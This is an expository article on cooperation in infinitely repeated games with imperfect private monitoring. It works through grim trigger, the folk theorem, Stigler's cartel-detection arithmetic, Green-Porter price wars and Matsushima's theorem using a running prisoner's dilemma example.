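# Cooperation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring

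## Repeated games and what the players can see

A repeated game is a mathematical model of a long-run relationship. The same players face the same decision repeatedly, and each can base its choice on what it has learned about earlier rounds. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, lists applications including collusion among firms, informal contracts between firms and their suppliers, the credibility of governments and the evolution of reciprocal altruism. In all of them, players who expect to meet again have something to lose. A firm that cheats its partner today can expect worse treatment later, and it will not cheat if it cares enough about the future.

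The threat works only if somebody notices the cheating. In games with imperfect private monitoring, each player gets a noisy signal of what the other did, which the other does not see. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, gives secret price-cutting, trade in goods of uncertain quality and errors of observation as examples. This setting is much harder to analyse than one in which everybody sees everything, so the easier case comes first.

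### The prisoner's dilemma

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. Here it is nearly always a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) write the payoffs with only two free numbers, g and l. The entries below are the payoffs of the player who chooses the row.

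| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, l is the loss from cooperating with a defector, and both are positive. Any prisoner's dilemma can be put in this form by subtracting the mutual defection payoff from every entry, then dividing by the difference between the mutual cooperation and mutual defection payoffs. This rescaling doesn't change the incentives. Authors often also require that 1 + g − l be less than 2, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

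The example from here on has g = l = 0.25. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1.25 instead of 1, and the cooperator gets −0.25.

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting yields a payoff of 1.25 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −0.25 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game (Ozdaglar, 2010, *Repeated Games*). It gives both players 0, while mutual cooperation would give them 1 each.

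### Discounting and grim trigger

Once the game repeats, a player has to compare payoffs at different dates. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away gets weight δ², and so on. If u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the payoffs of successive rounds, the player's payoff from the whole game is

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

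The factor (1 − δ) turns the sum into an average per round, so a player who gets 1 in every round gets 1 overall.

δ can be read as a measure of patience or as the probability that the relationship continues for another round. Experimenters use the second reading because they can end a game at random but cannot make it last forever. In the running example δ = 0.95, so on that reading the game has a 5% chance of ending after each round and lasts 20 rounds on average.

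The players do not know which round will be the last. If they did, both would defect in it, because nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before could then not affect the last one, so they would defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call this the classic example of how a fixed end shrinks the set of equilibria, though they add that cooperation seems likely in practice when the number of rounds is large.

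With no known end, the simplest way to support cooperation is grim trigger: cooperate until the first sign of defection, then defect for ever. Suppose for now that each player sees exactly what the other does, and that the other player uses grim trigger. A player who always cooperates averages 1. A player who defects today gets 1 + g once and then, since the other now defects for ever, nothing better than 0 in any later round. That averages (1 − δ)(1 + g). Cooperating is at least as good if

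1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g), which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The comparison is the same if a player waits until a later round to defect, because players face the same future in every round that follows unbroken cooperation.

The threat also has to be credible, meaning that a player must want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Once both players are set to defect for ever, a player who cooperates for a round gets −l instead of 0 and gains nothing by it later. Grim trigger is therefore a best reply after every possible history, including those that would not arise if both players followed it. Game theorists call a Nash equilibrium with this property subgame-perfect. No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, because a player who always defects gets at least 0 whatever the other does. Below the threshold, therefore, no strategies can keep both players cooperating in every round.

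In the running example the threshold is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and δ = 0.95 is well above it. A defector gains 0.25 once but loses a payoff of 1 in every later round, and those losses have a present value of 0.95/0.05 = 19. The average payoff per round is 1 from cooperating and 0.0625 from defecting. So if cooperation between these players breaks down, impatience cannot be the reason.

### The folk theorem and its limits

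Steady cooperation is only one of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players under perfect monitoring can sustain any feasible and individually rational payoffs in equilibrium. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it as an average over outcomes of the stage game. It is individually rational if each player gets more than the worst payoff the other can force on them, which is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

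The proof for the prisoner's dilemma is short and goes back to Friedman, whose result Fudenberg and Maskin restate. The players agree on a pattern of actions that produces the target payoffs, and if either departs from it, both defect forever. This punishment is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round. It also gives each player the lowest payoff that the other can force on them, so the players can reach any target. The proof is harder for other games because the harshest punishment may also hurt the punishers. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore have the players in two-player games punish each other for a limited number of rounds, and in larger games they reward those who carried out a punishment.

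The theorem covers even lopsided arrangements. In the running example, suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other defects in three rounds out of four. The first averages 0.0625 and the second 1.1875. Both averages are above 0, so the theorem applies, and sufficiently patient players can sustain this pattern as an equilibrium.

The theorem establishes which outcomes can be equilibria. Perpetual defection is always one of them, however patient the players are, so the theorem does not predict cooperation. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches" (quoted in Dal Bó and Fréchette). Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, make the same complaint about the standard theory with discounting, which typically cannot rule out any combination of actions. Analysts often avoid the problem by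 assuming that players will settle on a cooperative equilibrium if one exists.

The laboratory evidence goes against that assumption. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers, all on prisoner's dilemmas in which subjects saw each other's actions exactly. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated in the opening round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. So the condition on δ matters a good deal, but about half the subjects still defected when it held.

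Part of the reason is probably l, which does not appear in the threshold g/(1 + g) because that calculation assumes the other player is using grim trigger. Real subjects cannot be sure of this, and they cooperate less when l is larger. Under a stricter test, grim trigger must do at least as well as constant defection for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to use either. This requires δ ≥ (g + l)/(1 + g + l), or one third in the running example, which again passes. Among treatments that met the stricter test, average opening cooperation in the seventh game was higher, but still only 56%.

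### Perfect, public and private monitoring

So far each player has seen exactly what the other did. Theorists sort repeated games by how far the players fall short of this.

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees every past action. For example, the owners of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can see each other's prices.

Under public monitoring, all players see the same noisy signal of past actions. In Wolitzky's example, taken from a model by Green and Porter, several firms each decide how much to produce and then observe the market price. A low price may mean that a firm produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms cannot tell which, but because they all see the same price, they can agree in advance on what to do when it falls below a certain level.

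Under private monitoring, each player sees a noisy signal that the others do not see. For example, two traders might regularly exchange goods whose quality is hard to judge, each inspecting what it receives. A trader who finds a delivery disappointing does not know whether the other trader skimped or the inspection was wrong. Nor does that trader know how the other judged the goods it received. The cartel that George Stigler described in 1964, in which each firm sees only its own sales, has the same structure.

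Public and private monitoring differ in whether a player knows what the other player saw. Noise alone does not distinguish them, since a market price can be public and still be a very poor guide to what firms produced, while a private inspection can be right 99 times in 100.

### How good the signals are, and how they go together

Most of the models that follow use a signal with two values, good and bad. Its accuracy p is the probability that it matches the other player's action (good after cooperation, bad after defection). The signal is perfect at p = 1 and carries no information at p = 0.5. Between these values, a player may receive a bad signal about a partner who cooperated or a good signal about one who defected. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, point to anti-doping enforcement as a real case of punishment based on imperfect evidence. Under the Athlete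 Biological Passport, officials track an athlete's biological measurements over time and impose sanctions only when the accumulated record makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely.

A player's own payoff could reveal the other player's action. Someone who cooperated and then received exactly −0.25 would know that the other had defected, whatever the signal. The usual remedy, which Wolitzky explains, is to treat the entries in the payoff table as averages and let the payoff a player receives depend only on its own action and signal. With p = 0.9 in the running example, a cooperating player would receive about 1.16 with a good signal and about −0.41 with a bad one. These average 1 if the other player cooperates and −0.25 if it defects, matching the table, and the player learns nothing from the payoff that it didn't already know from the signal.

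A signal has full support if every value can occur after every combination of actions. Any two-valued signal with p between 0.5 and 1 has this property. Under full support, no finite run of observations proves that the other player defected, because a long string of bad signals is unlikely but possible even when the partner is honest.

Accuracy describes each player's signal separately, but how the two players' signals are related also matters a great deal. Signals are conditionally independent if, given the actions played, one player's signal gives no information about the other's. The probability of a pair of signals, given those actions, is then the product of the two separate probabilities. The traders' inspections would be conditionally independent if their mistakes were unrelated. Signals are correlated if a common cause can disturb both, as when a slump in demand cuts two firms' sales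 at once. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, calls signals that nearly always agree "almost public".

The table below assumes that p = 0.9 and that both players have just cooperated. The middle column shows one possible case of strong correlation.

| | Independent | Highly correlated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see a good signal | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Only the first player sees a bad signal | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
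| Only the second player sees a bad signal | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Both see a bad signal | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Chance that the other saw a bad signal, given that one's own was bad | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

Each player receives a false alarm one time in ten in all three columns, but the columns differ in the last row. With highly correlated signals, a player who sees a bad signal can be fairly confident that the other has seen one too, so the two can react together almost as if the signal were public. With independent signals, the player learns nothing about what the other saw. Cavounidis and colleagues concede that exact independence is a special case that is unlikely to arise often. Theorists still study it because it removes all shared information and so shows the difficulty most clearly.

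Private signals also call for a different notion of equilibrium. Under perfect monitoring, both players know the full history, so one can check whether a strategy is a best reply after each history. Under private monitoring, a player knows only its own past actions and the signals it received, which together form its private history. The usual standard is then sequential equilibrium. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) uses a definition that requires each player's strategy to be a best reply after every private history, given that player's beliefs about the others' private histories.

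Suppose two players with independent signals of accuracy 0.9 have both cooperated for ten rounds. The chance that the second player has received at least one false bad signal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the second player is using grim trigger, one such signal starts a permanent punishment, and the first player cannot directly observe whether the second has received one.

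## Secret price cutting and the problem of detecting it

Cartels are the classic case of private monitoring. Suppose the few firms in an industry agree to charge a high price. Any one of them can earn more by secretly giving some buyers a discount, provided the discounted price still covers the cost of the extra sales. The other firms do not see the discount, only that some of their customers have left, which also happens when no firm has secretly cut its price.

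Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, based a theory of collusion on the difficulty of detecting secret price cuts. Economists had usually modelled an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, by assuming how each firm would react to its rivals. Stigler instead assumed that the firms wanted to collude and asked when they could enforce their agreement.

Firms can get round the problem by fixing each firm's share of the market and inspecting output, or by assigning every buyer to a single seller, so that a discount wins little or no extra business. Stigler thought these methods the most efficient, but antitrust authorities can easily spot them, so he concentrated on firms that agree only on prices. Such firms could open their accounts to each other, but accounts give limited assurance, and only the buyers know what they paid. Buyers' reports are unreliable too. A buyer who reveals a discount,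 hoping that another seller will match it, may find the discount withdrawn, and some buyers make up offers to test the sellers.

### Discounts that leak out

Stigler's simplest calculation concerns discounts that rivals hear about. Let x be the probability that some rival hears of any one discount. The rivals miss a single discount with probability 1 − x, and they miss all of n discounts with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. The chance that they hear of at least one is therefore

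1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

If each discount has a 1% chance of being discovered (x = 0.01), a firm's risk of discovery is 9.6% when it gives 10 discounts, 63.4% when it gives 100, and 99.996% when it gives 1,000. These figures assume that each discount leaks independently of the others. If discounts tend to leak together, for instance because one sales agent handles them all, the risk grows more slowly.

A firm that cheats should therefore give its discounts to a few large buyers. Stigler predicted that colluding firms would charge numerous small retailers the agreed price, even while cutting prices to chain stores and industrial customers. He left small buyers out of the rest of his analysis.

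### Inferring cheating from lost customers

When buyers are large, a firm has to rely on circumstantial evidence of price cutting. A secret discount helps a cheating firm only if it brings in business, so rivals look for cheating in the movement of customers between sellers. Stigler defined perfect collusion as a state in which no buyer voluntarily changes sellers.

He also inferred from this that collusion should work best against buyers who report the prices they are offered, especially governments that open sealed bids in public, because the other firms then learn of any price cut. He expected it to work badly where the important buyers keep changing. Each office building, for example, is a separate purchase, and a builder that loses the contract cannot tell whether the winner cut its price unless the bidding is open.

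Most markets have some regular customers and some movement between sellers. One of Stigler's cases illustrates how much cheating this movement can conceal. It has 10 sellers and 100 buyers, all of equal size. Each seller has 10 regular customers, each of whom returns with probability 0.9 if nobody cheats.

A seller then expects to lose one customer per round of purchases. The standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that average, is √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.95. Under Stigler's rule, the seller becomes suspicious when its losses exceed the average by more than one standard deviation, which here means losing more than 1.95 customers.

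The seller then looks at where the customers who left went. If 1.95 customers scattered at random among nine rivals, each rival would receive 0.22 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The seller suspects a rival that exceeds this average by more than one standard deviation, so the threshold is about 0.655 customers. An honest rival would ordinarily have gained one ninth of a customer, or 0.111. A cheat can therefore take an average of 0.544 extra customers from each rival before reaching the threshold. That is 5.4% of the cheat's normal sales of 10, and the total from all nine rivals is about 49%, which Stigler rounds to 50%.

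The table gives his results for other markets with 10 sellers. Each entry is the undetected gain from a single rival, as a percentage of the cheat's normal sales.

| Chance that a customer returns | 100 buyers | 200 buyers | 400 buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.70 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

The scope for cheating shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of buyers, because random gains and losses average out over more buyers. It grows as customers become less loyal, which gives buyers a reason to spread their orders. The gain from each rival hardly depends on the number of sellers, so the total gain rises as the number of sellers increases. With 100 buyers and 90% repeat custom, a cheat can gain a total of about 12% when there are three sellers and more than 100% when there are 20.

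Firms can narrow this scope for undetected cheating by pooling what they know. In the 10-seller example, the nine honest sellers have 90 customers between them and expect to lose nine per round. The standard deviation of this total is only 2.85 customers, three times that of a single seller, although the pool has nine times as many customers. Only one firm is outside the pool, so the members know who gained. The cheat can take at most 2.85 extra customers before the pool suspects it, or 28.5% of its normal sales instead of 49%. (Stigler's table gives 28.5%, which agrees with his formula, while his text has 28.9%.) Stigler acknowledged that pooling is less reliable in practice, since one of the members may be the cheat.

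The suspicion rule also produces many false alarms. Stigler put the chance that an honest rival exceeds both thresholds at about 10%. But a seller watches nine rivals, and customers come in whole numbers. A seller with 10 customers, each of whom stays with probability 0.9, loses two or more in 26% of rounds by chance alone. If the lost customers all go to rivals, at least one rival has gained a whole customer, which is above the threshold of 0.655. So each seller would suspect somebody in about a quarter of rounds even if every firm kept to the agreement.

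A seller could wait for more evidence, because chance is less likely to explain continuing losses than losses in a single round. Stigler thought this would help little unless buyers purchased often. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare the seller to a gambler who suspects a loaded die and has to keep losing money to find out. The more a firm's sales normally vary, the longer it has to wait, and a cheat keeps its extra profits in the meantime.

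### Stigler's evidence

Stigler tested the theory on the data he could find, most of which concerned the number of sellers. In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates were about 5% above average in cities with one evening paper and 5% below in cities with two. Among 345 Midwestern radio stations, advertising prices were only about 0.7% lower when a county had 10% more stations. Across 17 industries, profits rose with concentration only when the four largest firms had more than about 80% of output. Many theories of competition would predict results like these.

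Data from the steel industry come closer to testing the information argument. Across eight steel products in 1939, average discounts from list prices were larger where buyers' prices varied more. Stigler took this variation as a sign of poor market knowledge. The correlation is strong (about 0.91 on his figures), but it may be partly mechanical. If some buyers pay the list price and others get a discount, a bigger discount raises both the average discount and the spread of prices.

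Stigler judged the evidence "fairly favorable to the theory" but not strong support for it. He hoped for better tests from lawsuits against makers of electrical equipment, which would make it possible to compare prices in public bids with those in private negotiations. Carlton and Peltzman agree that his tests missed what was new in the theory. They still consider the theory central to merger policy around the world, because it directs regulators' attention to how quickly firms can learn each other's prices. Price information that looks useful to buyers can also help sellers police a cartel.

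### One price that all firms see

Stigler explained when a firm would suspect cheating, but not how it should respond. Edward Green and Robert Porter worked that out in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) for firms that choose their output privately and then all see the same noisy market price.

*Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) describes strategies in which the firms hold output down as long as the price stays at or above an agreed trigger. If the price falls below the trigger, they start a price war, in which each firm produces what it would in a one-shot game. After a fixed number of rounds, T, they return to collusion.

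The payoffs of the running example show how long the war has to be. Let two firms earn 1 each in a round of collusion and 0 in a round of war, while a firm that cheats during collusion earns 1.25. The discount factor is again 0.95. Suppose that the price falls below the trigger in 10% of rounds when both firms comply and in 20% when one of them cheats. If V is the average payoff of a firm at the start of a collusive phase, then

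V = (1 − δ) + δ[0.9V + 0.1δᵀV].

Collusion continues with probability 0.9, which gives the term 0.9V. In the other 10% of cases, the firm earns nothing for T rounds before collusion resumes, so its future is worth only δᵀV.

Cheating earns a firm 0.25 immediately but raises the chance of a price war by 10 percentage points. A three-round war costs the firm about 2.13 in present value, so the added risk costs it about 0.21, and cheating is profitable. A four-round war costs about 2.61, so the added risk costs about 0.26, just enough to deter cheating. V is then about 0.74.

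Neither firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and both know this, so when the price falls they can be sure that demand was weak. They still start a price war, because cheating would become profitable if low prices went unpunished. A collusive phase lasts 10 rounds on average and each price war lasts four, so the firms spend two rounds in seven in price wars. Carlton and Peltzman note that critics have objected to this feature of the model.

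Both firms see the common price fall at the same moment, so they start a price war in the same round and neither fights while the other is still trying to collude. They can also count the rounds until the war ends. During the war, each firm does best by producing its one-shot quantity, because the other is doing so and nothing it does will change the end date. Once the war is over, each has reason to restrict its output again because it knows the other will.

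Levin explains that the firms can lower the trigger price to have fewer price wars, but this makes cheating more tempting. They can also deter cheating better by making the wars longer, but longer wars waste more profit.

Greater patience doesn't remove the loss either. Wolitzky calculates the best payoff that two partners can reach if they watch one public signal and always act alike. In the notation used here, with a for the chance of a bad signal when both comply and b for the chance when one cheats, it is

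1 − ga/(b − a).

In the example, this gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.75. The four-round war gives slightly less because wars last a whole number of rounds. Once the players are patient enough for such an equilibrium to exist, δ has no effect on the best payoff. More patient players need a smaller chance of punishment to deter them from cheating, but each punishment lowers their payoff by more, and the two effects cancel. A better signal would raise the best payoff to about 0.94 if, for example, cheating raised the chance of a low price to 50% instead of 20%.

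Whether collusion requires price wars of this kind depends on what the firms cannot see. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2002), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, study firms that see each other's prices but not each other's costs, which change from round to round. If the firms are patient and punishments fall on all of them equally, the best scheme needs no price wars. In many settings, the firms charge the same price whatever their current costs. They lose some profit because the firm with the lowest costs does not make all the sales, but no firm has a reason to misrepresent its costs.

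### Why public signals make the game tractable

Infinitely repeated games allow too many strategies to examine one by one. Theorists can avoid doing so when players condition their actions only on public signals. After any sequence of signals, every player then knows what the others' strategies prescribe, and the remaining game has the same form as the original. An analyst can therefore summarize the future with one number per player, the player's expected payoff from the next round on, and make these numbers depend on today's signal to reward or punish the players. Levin compares this to an employer who promises a bonus for good results. In the repeated game, however, no court enforces the promise, so the promised payoffs must themselves be equilibrium payoffs of the remaining game.

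Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, turned this idea into a general method. A set of payoffs is self-generating if the players can achieve each payoff in it by choosing actions today and promising future payoffs from the same set, with no player wanting to deviate from those actions. Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

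Grim trigger under perfect monitoring gives a small example, a set containing only the payoff pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0). The players get 0 each if both defect today and expect 0 from then on. They get 1 each if both cooperate today, expecting 1 from then on if neither defects and 0 otherwise. The set is self-generating exactly when δ is at least g/(1 + g), the grim trigger threshold. The same test works with noisy public signals, and Abreu and colleagues also give an iterative procedure for computing the set of equilibrium payoffs.

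The method led to a folk theorem for noisy public signals. To exceed the limit of 0.75, the players have to avoid joint punishments such as price wars, which destroy profit for both. If the signal showed which player had probably cheated, they could instead transfer payoffs from that player to the other without reducing the total. A single market price cannot support this, because a low price is equally strong evidence against both firms.

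Suppose instead that there are two public signals, one about each player, and that each is right 90% of the time. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which a player pays the other a fine whenever its own signal is bad. In the running example, the fine must be at least 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. A defection raises the chance of paying from 10% to 90%, so it adds 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25 to the expected fine, which cancels the gain. Honest players also pay fines one time in ten, but on average they receive as many as they pay. A player who refuses to pay faces permanent defection and would lose far more than 0.3125. Both players average 1 per round despite the noisy signals. If players cannot pay each other, very patient ones can do nearly as well by giving the wronged player better treatment in later rounds.

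Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, proved the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain, at least approximately, the same range of payoffs as under perfect monitoring if the public signal is informative enough. Each player's actions must affect the signal probabilities in different ways. For any two players, there must also be some pattern of play in which a deviation by one changes those probabilities differently from a deviation by the other. If these conditions hold, the signals can be very noisy. Levin points out that the conditions require at least as many possible signals as a player has actions, which he considers quite a strong demand. He also shows why players generally cannot reach the efficient payoffs exactly without outside payments. Every possible signal would have to lead to the same future, so nothing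 would deter cheating.

The theorem fixes the number of players and the quality of the signals, then lets the players become more patient. For large groups, however, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that when independent noise affects the signal about each player, cooperation is impossible if the signals carry too little information per player relative to the players' discount rate.

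### What Stigler left open

Each firm in Stigler's cartel sees only its own sales, so the cartel lacks the public signal on which all of this depends. Wolitzky notes that games of this kind have no comparably large class of equilibria in which one can summarize future play by promised payoffs that all players know.

Carlton and Peltzman point out that Stigler never specified how the firms reach their agreement or what happens when one of them detects cheating. His threshold of one standard deviation is a convention, not derived from the firms' gains and losses. Green and Porter did weigh those gains and losses, but in a model where all the firms see the same signal. In Stigler's market, a seller that loses two customers in one round has to decide alone whether to start a price war, while its rivals may have had an ordinary round and suspect nothing. Stigler did not establish whether the seller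 would gain by carrying out the punishment.

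## Why private signals undo ordinary punishment

Stigler left open whether a player gains by carrying out a punishment, and the running example is simple enough to settle this. Two players with g = l = 0.25 and δ = 0.95 receive independent signals that are correct with probability 0.9. Both intend to play grim trigger, defecting forever after the first bad signal. Both cooperate in round one, but the first player receives a bad signal.

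### A single bad signal

In an equilibrium, each player knows the other's strategy, though not what the other has seen. Grim trigger always starts with cooperation, so before looking at its signal the first player is certain that the other cooperated. A defector produces a bad signal with probability 0.9 and a cooperator produces one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the chance that the other defected is now

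(0 × 0.9) / (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.

The signal must therefore be an error. The first player also knows that it cooperated, so with probability 0.9 the second player received a good signal and is still cooperating.

Suppose the first player punishes anyway. If the second player is still cooperating, the first earns 1.25 in round two and again in each later round until the second receives a bad signal. The second player misses a defection one time in ten, so these earnings have a present value of 1.25/(1 − 0.95 × 0.1) = 1.38. If the second player has already begun to defect, the first earns nothing. The probability that the second player is still cooperating is 0.9, so punishing is worth 0.9 × 1.38 = 1.24.

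Now suppose the first player overlooks this one signal and plays grim trigger afresh from round two. Let A be the value of doing so if the other is still cooperating. Then

A = 1 + 0.95 × [0.81A + 0.09 × 1.38 + 0.09 × (−0.28)].

With probability 0.81, both players see good signals and keep cooperating. With probability 0.09, only the first player sees a bad signal and starts to defect against a cooperator, which is worth 1.38 to the first player. With probability 0.09, only the second player sees a bad signal, and the first player loses 0.28 on average before noticing the defection. Solving for A, the first player's value when both are cooperating, gives 4.75. Ignoring a bad signal is then worth 0.9 × 4.75 − 0.1 × 0.28 = 4.25, more than three times as much as punishing.

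Punishing would be better than this alternative only if the chance that the other player was still cooperating were below about 8%, and it is 90%. Bad signals in later rounds do carry some information, because by then the other player may have begun to punish. But if the first player has cooperated twice and its second signal is bad, the chance that the other is still cooperating is 45%, still far above the threshold for punishing.

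Grim trigger would deter defection if players believed the threat. Against an opponent who uses it, a player gets 4.75 by using it too and only 1.38 by defecting from the start. But a player who sees a bad signal does not want to carry out the threat, for reasons that Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) describe in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The opponent does not know about the signal. Defecting in response will probably cause the opponent to see a bad signal and start punishing too, whereas ignoring the signal will probably keep the opponent cooperating.

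Green and Porter's firms also punish even when nobody has cheated, but each can count on the other to start the price war in the same round, which a player with a private signal cannot do. Aoyagi and colleagues give a condition for grim trigger to be an equilibrium when both players see both signals, and the running example easily meets it. Each round, cooperation would end with probability 0.19, and the players' average payoff would be only about 0.22 per round, but they would carry out the punishment. They would not carry it out if the signals were private, even though the signals would be just as noisy.

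### Ignored signals deter nobody

If both players ignore bad signals from round one, either can defect in that round and gain 0.25 without being punished. Jehiel and Samuelson (2021), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, call this "a license to defect". So grim trigger fails because players will not carry out the punishment, but if they never punish, they will not cooperate.

Delaying the punishment does not help. Suppose the players agree to ignore signals from round one and act on bad signals from round two onwards. Both will then defect in round one, and round two becomes the first round in which they are supposed to cooperate. A player who sees a bad signal in round two is again certain that it is an error, and believes the other player is very probably still cooperating.

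The problem can arise even when only one side's signals are private. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, consider a customer who buys repeatedly from one seller. The seller sees whether the customer buys, but only the customer sees how each purchase turns out, and even a good product sometimes turns out badly. If the seller's strategy is to always supply high quality, the customer knows that a bad purchase was bad luck and keeps buying. The seller can then supply low quality without losing the customer.

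### A two-round version

Wolitzky reduces the problem to two rounds, which makes it possible to prove that no cleverer punishment would do. The players first play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| Round one | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

They then play a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other:

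| Round two | Other plays G | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Play G** | 3 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 1 |

The second round stands for the rest of a long relationship, which can go well (both play G) or badly (both play B). Both outcomes are equilibria of that round, so the players can use B as a punishment.

Under perfect monitoring, the players can cooperate in round one, then play G if both did so and B otherwise. A player who complies gets 2 + 3 = 5, and one who defects gets 3 + 1 = 4. The punishment is credible because each player expects the other to play B after a defection.

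Now suppose the players receive independent private signals of accuracy 0.9, and each plans to play G after a good signal and B after a bad one. A player who has cooperated and sees a bad signal still expects the other to play G with probability 0.9. Playing G therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing B has an expected payoff of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. B would be the better choice only if the other player were more than 75% likely to play B. With the highly correlated signals tabulated earlier, that probability would be 90%, and the player would punish. With independent signals, both play G whatever they see, so a player who defects in round one gets 3 + 3 = 6 instead of the 5 from cooperating.

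Wolitzky's proof covers every strict equilibrium, one in which any change of strategy would make a player worse off. It has four steps.

1. In a strict equilibrium nobody randomizes, because a player randomizes only between actions that are equally good. Each player therefore knows for certain what the other does in round one.
2. Because the signals are independent, a player's own signal gives no information about what the other saw. The chance that the other will play G in round two, x, is the same after a good signal as after a bad one.
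3. Playing G is worth 3x and playing B is worth 1 − x. Strictness rules out a tie, so one of the two is better, and it is the same one after either signal. The player's choice in round two cannot depend on what it saw.
4. The same is true of the other player, so nothing that either does in round one affects round two. Defecting in round one pays 1 more than cooperating against either action, and both defect.

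The proof does not depend on the number 0.9 or on how severe the punishment is. If the payoff from mutual B were −100 instead of 1, each player would be even more eager to avoid mutual B, and a player who saw a bad signal would still have no reason to expect it.

### Matsushima's theorem

Matsushima (1991), in *On the theory of repeated games with private information*, made the argument for infinitely repeated games. In the form in which Wolitzky states it, the theorem has five premises:

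- The stage game has only one Nash equilibrium, and players do not randomize in it. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies.
- Signals are conditionally independent.
- Signals have full support, so bad signals occur even when everybody complies. The players therefore sometimes have to carry out any punishment they have planned, and they must be willing to do so.
- Players use pure strategies, which means that they never randomize.
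- Players do not react to irrelevant information. If two private histories leave a player with the same beliefs about the other's private history, the player behaves in the same way after both.

Under these conditions, the only equilibrium is to play the stage-game equilibrium in every period, so in the prisoner's dilemma both players always defect.

The proof extends the two-round argument one round at a time. Since strategies are pure, both players' actions in round one are fixed in advance. Given those actions, a player's signal gives no information about the other player's signal, so the player enters round two with the same beliefs whatever it saw. By the last premise, it then also acts the same way, so the actions of round two are fixed in advance too. The same reasoning applies to every later round. Since neither player's action affects what the other does later, each does what is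 best for the current round alone.

Having several equilibria in the stage game would not make cooperation possible, as Wolitzky's two-round example suggests. Bhaskar and van Damme give the example of two fruit traders who can send good fruit, send bad fruit or refuse to trade. Exchanging bad fruit and not trading are both equilibria of a single round, so with public signals the traders could sustain good quality by threatening not to trade, even if they met only twice. With independent private signals, they cannot do so in pure strategies over any finite number of meetings, because a trader who receives spoiled fruit concludes that it spoiled on the way.

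Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, leaves out the premise about irrelevant information when restating the theorem, and reports only that "in general" a pure-strategy equilibrium must consist of stage-game equilibria. The abstract of *On the theory of repeated games with private information* makes the weaker claim that constant repetition is the only "reasonable" pure-strategy equilibrium. The difference matters only when a player is exactly indifferent between two actions. The player then loses nothing by letting a meaningless signal decide between them, and the usual definition of equilibrium allows this.

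### A break at perfect accuracy

The theorem holds at every accuracy below 1, however small the noise, but at an accuracy of exactly 1, grim trigger supports full cooperation. Bhaskar and van Damme call this "a dramatic discontinuity".

The table repeats the earlier calculation for more accurate signals to show how the break comes about. In each row, both players intend to use grim trigger, and one of them has cooperated in round one and received a bad signal. The last two columns give that player's present values from round two on.

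| Accuracy of signals | Chance that the other is still cooperating | Value of punishing | Value of overlooking the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.24 | 4.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 14.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.25 | 19.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

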